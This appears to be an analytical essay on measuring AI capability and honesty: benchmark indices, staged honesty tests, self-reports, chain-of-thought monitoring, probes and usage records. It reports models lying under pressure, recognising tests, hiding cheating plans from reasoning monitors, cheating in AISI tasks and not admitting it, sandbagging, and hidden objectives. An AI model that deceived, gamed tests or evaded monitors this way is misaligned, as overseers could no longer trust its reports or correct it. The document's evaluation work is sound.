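WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Suppose another model scores 50% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Its WeirdML score suggests an ECI of 145.4, and its ARC-AGI score suggests about 150. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the model's estimated ECI will be closer to 150, because scores on a steeper benchmark change more with ECI near the benchmark's difficulty.

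An advantage of this approach is that models do not all have to take the same tests. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, and uses models that have taken both old and new benchmarks to connect the two. Josiah Wedgwood similarly used the expansion of silver to connect his clay scale to Fahrenheit. In both cases, errors in the connecting measurements can distort the rest of the scale. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the current version of the ECI gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. These estimates account for noise in the scores, but not for the possibility that describing a model's capability takes more than one number.

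Epoch AI's index is roughly a reflective measure and the other index is roughly a formative one, so the choice of tests should matter less for Epoch AI's index, provided that the one-ability model is right. But if Epoch AI added 20 mathematics benchmarks, its estimate of "general" capability would probably move towards mathematical ability, even though nobody had set a weight by hand.

### What a single number hides

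OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost the same on both indices. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave each 53 points in September. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports ECI scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. A software company that chose Astra for its higher general score would have chosen the model that did worse on software benchmarks.

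The differences can be much larger than this. Raschka, who compares models on his website, gives Mistral Large 4 a total of 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The total would rise to 29.0 if knowledge work had 40% of the weight and the other categories 20% each, and fall to 23.4 if science had the 40% instead. Either set of weights could be right, depending on what the buyer needs.

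The total also includes qualities that many people would not call intelligence. AA-Omniscience penalizes hallucination, which it defines as giving a wrong answer when the model should admit that it does not know. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the current weight of 5%, that improvement adds about 0.05 × 41, or 2 points, to the index. Astra gained 6 points in all, so perhaps a third of its progress came from admitting ignorance more often. This is a valuable improvement, but someone who reads the index as a measure of problem-solving would mistake it for a gain in that ability.

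A score from this index also means little without its version number. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 on version 4.1. By September, the newer Fable 5.1 had only 53, presumably because the tests had become harder. Astra's score has changed too, and Artificial Analysis now lists it as 57. ECI is meant to allow comparisons over time, so Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) could report Claude Fable 5.2's 174 points in November as a record in *The Epoch Brief*. But Epoch AI notes that adding data can slightly change older models' scores.

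Epoch AI also warns that a specialised model can get a low ECI despite excelling in its own field, and that companies can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If a company trains on material that resembles many benchmarks, all its scores rise together, so neither an average nor a fitted ability will reveal the problem, but questions the company has never seen can. Artificial Analysis uses 657 private tasks for AutomationBench-AA, although that test makes up only 5% of its index.

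## Measuring the safety of an AI system by several kinds of test

A benchmark shows only how a model answers prepared questions. Someone who wants to know whether a model is honest can also ask it about itself, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, examine its internal activity, and check records of its ordinary use. These sources differ much more than two benchmarks do, so their faults may differ more too. This matters because safety benchmarks with the same label often disagree, as Desai and colleagues found.

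### Five kinds of evidence about honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another. A model is accurate if its belief is true, and it lies if it contradicts its belief to get somebody to accept what it says. Suppose a model correctly answers 11.4% when asked a neutral question about the US poverty rate in 2020. If it then writes 4% in a speech for a politician who wants a lower figure, it lies. A model that gives 9% both times is inaccurate but honest.

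MASK is a staged test. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false with neutral questions that establish what it believes. Staged tests put every model in the same situation, which makes the models easy to compare. But a model may treat the situation as fiction, in which case a false statement isn't deceptive. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided names like "John Doe" and silly requests, such as asking the model to say that the Moon is made of cheese.

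Asking a model about itself is easy and can reveal lies that an investigator would otherwise miss. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether each of its answers to prompts that pressured it to lie was true. Its replies agreed with the researchers' labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. The weakness of self-reports is that training also shapes how a model describes itself.

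A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can show whether it knowingly gave a false answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors do far better when they read the chain of thought than when they see only actions and final outputs. But *Monitoring monitorability* warns that the chain of thought does not represent all of a model's computation and may not be faithful to it.

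Investigators can also train a probe, a simple formula that combines numbers from inside the model, to distinguish lies from sincere answers. The probe may detect a lie that the model's words do not reveal, but it may also respond to something else the lies in its training examples had in common, such as role-play.

Records of ordinary use come closest to the behaviour people care about. But users rarely ask the neutral questions that would show what a model believes, so a false statement in the records could be a mistake rather than a lie.

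| Evidence | What it can show about honesty | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in staged tests | Whether the model lies under known pressure | It recognises the test or treats it as fiction |
| Reports about itself | Lies that nobody else noticed | Training shapes its description of itself |
| Written reasoning | Whether it gave a false answer knowingly | It leaves out steps |
| Internal signals | Information missing from its words | The probe responds to topic or style |
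| Records of ordinary use | What happens outside tests | Nobody knows its belief, and monitors miss cases |

In December 2026, OpenAI described a similar mixture of fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI agents that deliberately search for bad behaviour. According to a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the company considers the combination more convincing than any one method, but acknowledges that the agents can find a fault without showing how common it is. The combination is as strong as OpenAI says only if the methods do not all go wrong for the same reason.

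### What models report and what they do

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave personality questionnaires to 12 models trained to follow instructions, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. It counted as sycophantic if it changed its answer to agree. Only about 24% of the links between a reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

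The questionnaires may be only part of the problem. Han and colleagues expected, for example, that agreeable models would be more sycophantic because agreeable people are. A model's answers could describe it accurately even if the two traits aren't linked in models as they are in people.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, removed this difficulty by writing 300 questionnaire items about things that language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers grouped into five very reliable traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to everyday requests. Three AI judges rated every reply for the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

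| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

People and AI judges agreed fairly well about how cautious each model was, but the models' own reports of their caution were almost unrelated to either set of ratings. Random error in the human ratings cannot explain this, because they were reliable enough to allow correlations of between 0.55 and 0.78. Self-reports matched the ratings best for verbosity, although that correlation of 0.40 is uncertain with so few models. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

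*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports often failed to predict how 25 models ranked on behaviour. It points out that some mismatches are reasonable. For example, a model may report that it generally recommends considering the other person's view, but advise against doing so when that view is harmful.

GPT-4o did much better when Ren and colleagues asked it about its lies. It had to judge one answer that was still in the conversation, whereas a questionnaire requires the model to describe its tendencies across conversations it cannot look up. Self-reports are probably more trustworthy when they concern something specific and recent.

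Stated preferences can also agree with behaviour. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let them explore four virtual rooms containing letters to read. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model, respectively. In some sessions, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the room with criticism cost 2. In others, the model earned 20 coins for entering the room with criticism and 2 for entering its favourite. The table shows the percentage of letters read by each model that came from its favourite room. A figure of 25% would suggest no preference.

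| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Critical room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When no coins were involved, the choices Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 made matched what they said, but Sonnet 3.7's did not. The sessions with coins are harder to interpret because the models paid or earned coins for entering a room, whether or not they read anything there.

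Tagliabue and Dung argue that when independent measures agree across many conditions, the best explanation is that they measure the same thing. Their two measures are not fully independent, since training that makes a model write about consciousness could also make it open letters on the subject. Such a model would still have a stable tendency, which is a preference in one sense of the word. But the agreement is weaker evidence about the model's wellbeing, which Tagliabue and Dung ultimately wanted to measure.

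The models also took a wellbeing questionnaire scored from 42 to 294. Repeated scores under the same instructions typically varied by only about 5 points, but telling Opus 4 to put its answers in a code block raised its average score from 178 to 204. Like the forehead thermometer in winter, the questionnaire gave consistent readings that depended heavily on something irrelevant, in this case the format of the answers.

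### Tests that models recognise

Staged tests, questionnaires and most probes share a possible source of error, because a model may recognise that someone is testing it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests when asked afterwards, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The share of tests in which the model mentioned the test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who only searched transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

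The 45.5% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes real use for a test, because a model that called every conversation a test would correctly identify 100% of the tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for internal signals instead. In all six models studied, a probe could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use, with an AUC above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5). The models' internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, but the difference may reflect only the prompts' style and may not affect the models' behavior.

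Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested provide better evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2025 study in which Schoen and colleagues inserted remarks about being tested into models' reasoning, or removed them, and found that this changed how often the models took covert actions. It also cites a study in which raising or lowering test awareness affected safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied across models.

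Suppose a model lies in 20% of real situations of a certain kind, recognises 45% of tests, and never lies in a test it recognises. Its measured rate of lying is 0.55 × 20%, or 11%. If its successor lies just as often in real situations but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 2%. Five different tests would all show the same false improvement if each model recognised all five equally often. Averaging the results would not remove the error, just as it would not for thermometers that share an error.

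The error can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences. According to РБК-Украина, OpenAI found that models that showed more signs of "metagaming" (reasoning about the test itself) heeded warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests. An investigator therefore cannot correct every safety score downwards on the assumption that it is too favourable.

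### Graders that make the same mistakes

AI judges now grade many safety tests because there are too many answers for people to read. In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A judge may therefore accept a false statement because it would have made the same mistake.

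MASK partly avoids this problem because its judge only has to work out what each answer claims. A program then compares the model's claim under pressure with its belief. A judge that is wrong about poverty can still distinguish a claim of 11.4% from a claim of 4%. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, and the automated result matched theirs in 86.4%, leaving about 20 disagreements. Scattered errors mostly add noise, but errors that are more common with one company's style of writing can change how the models rank.

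Contreras's figures for responsiveness suggest a subtler shared error. The models' reports about themselves correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Suppose a single trait lies behind all three, with loadings of a for self-reports, b for judges and c for people. Self-reports and people should then correlate at ac. The other two correlations are ab and bc, and their product, ab²c, cannot be larger than ac because b is at most 1. But here the product is

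0.53 × 0.59 ≈ 0.31

which is larger than 0.18. Random error in the human ratings would not explain this, since it would lower 0.18 and 0.59 by the same proportion. With only 25 models, however, chance could. Contreras accordingly calls the pattern suggestive.

The judges may have liked the same "helpful assistant" manner that the models' self-descriptions conveyed. Length and formatting did not account for the link. The judges did seem to rely on length when rating verbosity, since their ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges came from three companies and never rated models from their own company, which is sensible but does not remove a bias that all three share. An investigator who had checked self-reported responsiveness only against AI judges would have thought the questionnaire worked.

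### Training that changes only the signal

Training can also improve a measurement without changing the property it is meant to measure. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model eventually learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but continued to cheat. Anyone who measured its honesty by reading the reasoning would have seen a great improvement.

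A prompt can change a model's self-reports while having little effect on its behavior. Han and colleagues instructed models to be agreeable, then tested how well different measures could identify which models had received the instruction. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received it by e^3.95, or about 52. The same increase in sycophancy score multiplied those odds by only e^0.03, or about 1.03.

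A good score on a safety test can have more than one explanation. In December 2026, the company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, with some other companies' models above 10%. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models not to cheat, or they may have trained them on situations much like these 25. Gray Swan warns that models can learn shortcuts when their training rewards passing a check rather than doing the work behind it. New scenarios that look quite different would help distinguish these explanations.

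Written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence even where nobody has trained a model to hide anything. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by AISI researchers, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the findings, one of which concerns how much a model can work out without writing anything down. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

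If a model can plan a lie without writing the plan down, written reasoning that shows no sign of deception is weak evidence of honesty. Investigators will have to reassess how much weight to give written reasoning with each new model.

### Three ways to detect cheating

AISI's study of cheating shows how far three different measures of the same behaviour can diverge. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find strings of text hidden in simulated computer systems, with 475 runs per model. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model broke a rule or took a shortcut the task did not allow, such as looking up the answer online. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 runs) for GPT-5.4.

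Those rates come from records of the models' actions. But when asked, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). If this held for GPT-5.4, an investigator who relied on admissions would have counted at most 33 of its 67 runs. The models' written reasoning did not make up for the missing admissions, since some models wrote almost nothing about the step in question.

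Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "cheating". The Decoder reports that models often acknowledged an action but described it as permitted. A question such as "Did you search for the answer online?" would test whether a model reports its actions truthfully, without also testing whether it shares AISI's view of the rules.

A model can also judge an action correctly and take it anyway. The Indian Express reports in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that, in a later AISI study, Anthropic's Mythos 5 agreed that an action would be harmful and then took it. Asking only for the model's judgement would have given false reassurance about its behaviour.

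The records of actions are incomplete too. An AI monitor searched them, and AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Two imperfect methods can help to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists count fish this way, by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose a monitor of actions and a reader of written reasoning each find 48 cheating runs, and 35 of these are the same. If the methods are independent, the reader should find the same share of all the cheating runs as of the monitor's 48, so the total is about

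48 × 48 / 35 ≈ 66

The estimate is too low if some cases are easy for both methods to find. Suppose there are 100 cheating runs, 40 blatant and 60 subtle, and each method catches 90% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each method then finds 36 + 12 = 48 runs, with an overlap of about 35. The investigator would find 61 runs in total and estimate that about five more remained, when there were actually 39 more.

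### Searching for a planted fault

In most safety tests, nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a fault into a model and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated scoring system used in its training would reward, even when that meant something absurd, such as adding chocolate to recipes that did not need it. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

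Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden aim, using methods that included analysing the model's internal activity, giving it unusual prompts and searching its training data. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed, which shows that conversation alone can miss a hidden aim. The agreement between the three successful teams is weaker evidence than three independent discoveries would be, because they all had access to the same training data.

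Other faults are harder to find. In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. One team trained several models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. The sandbagging models imitated weaker models too convincingly to be identified from their answers. Training them on a correct demonstration restored their full performance, but the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging.

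Jordan Taylor, who works on oversight at AISI, wrote in a personal capacity that investigators can usually find planted aims today if the model is aware of them, but that today's conditions may be easier than future ones. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because their designers can describe them in a sentence and have trained the model on examples. A method probably needs to find planted faults to be good enough, but it may find them and still miss others.

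### A design for honesty and accuracy

An investigator could adapt Campbell and Fiske's matrix to test whether measures of honesty work. The design below uses three methods to measure honesty and accuracy, the two properties that Ren and colleagues separated.

| Method | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Staged test | Share of answers under pressure that match the model's answers to neutral questions | Share of answers to neutral questions that are true |
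| Model's own report | Share of its earlier answers that it later calls sincere | Its estimate of how many questions it answered correctly |
| Records of use, checked by people | How often its accounts of its work match the log of its actions | How often its factual statements match reliable sources |

Nobody knows what a model believes in ordinary use, but the log helps with this problem. If a model reports that it tested a program and the log shows that it did not, the model had the information it needed to answer truthfully. It may still have lost track of what it had done during a long task, so people would have to check a sample of such cases.

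The investigator should also choose models trained with similar amounts of computation. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training computation correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. If computation were the only link between accuracy and honesty, the two would correlate at about 0.87 × −0.60, or −0.52. Those models are now old, and the relation may have changed. But if newer models showed a similar relation, it would be hard to tell a measure of honesty from a reversed measure of training computation.

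If the measures work, the correlations across such models might look like this:

| | Honesty, test | Honesty, report | Honesty, use | Accuracy, test | Accuracy, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, report | **0.50** | | | | |
| Honesty, use | **0.55** | **0.45** | | | |
| Accuracy, test | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | | |
| Accuracy, report | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | **0.50** | |
| Accuracy, use | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | **0.65** | **0.45** |

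The bold figures, where different methods measure the same property, are clearly the highest. Two properties measured by the same method correlate at between 0.15 and 0.25, which suggests a little method variance. The rest are close to zero. Departures from this pattern would suggest particular faults:

| What the investigator finds | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The staged test of honesty correlates at 0.6 with all three measures of accuracy | The test rewards knowledge, as many "truthfulness" benchmarks do |
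| The two self-reports correlate at 0.7 with each other and hardly at all with anything else | They measure how favourably a model describes itself |
| The test and the self-report agree about honesty, but neither agrees with the records | Models recognise the tests, or honesty about facts differs from honesty about one's own work |
| All 15 correlations are about 0.6 | Something general, such as more careful training by some companies, affects every score |
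| The measures of honesty are reliable but do not agree at all | At least two of them fail, or honesty is not a single property |

Several of these patterns have more than one possible explanation, and it may take an experiment to tell which is right. The investigator could train a copy of one model to do better on the staged test, then see whether the copy's reports about its own work become more truthful. If only the test score improves, the training has not made the model more honest.

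The design also needs many models. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.15, so the investigator could not confidently distinguish it from 0.25. Counting several versions of one company's model as separate cases makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the versions probably share most of their training. Contreras's 25 models came from 17 developers.

### From many models to one

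Even if the matrix looked perfect, it would not show whether a particular model is honest. Suppose the staged test and the records of use correlate at 0.8 across models, and scores on both follow a bell curve. A model that scores one standard deviation above average on the test still has about a 9% chance of being less honest than average in ordinary use. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 28%.

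Individual models can depart from the general pattern in either direction. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average of Contreras's 25 models, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average. In Han and colleagues' study, the links between self-report and behaviour were generally no better than chance, but for the largest Qwen model, 82% of them were in the expected direction. A developer who assumed that either model resembled the rest would have been wrong.

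Correlations also don't show whether scores are at the right level. If every model lied three times as often in ordinary use as in the test, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, but every test score would be far too favourable. The correlation may not hold for a new model that has had training none of the others had, perhaps on the test itself.

The investigator therefore has to study a single model across many situations, for example by comparing its answers in staged tests with its behavior on similar tasks in ordinary use. This takes a lot of data when lies are rare. If people check 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no lies, the true rate could still be 1%, because a model that lies in 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing. A model with that 1% rate that holds a million conversations a day would lie in 10,000 of them.
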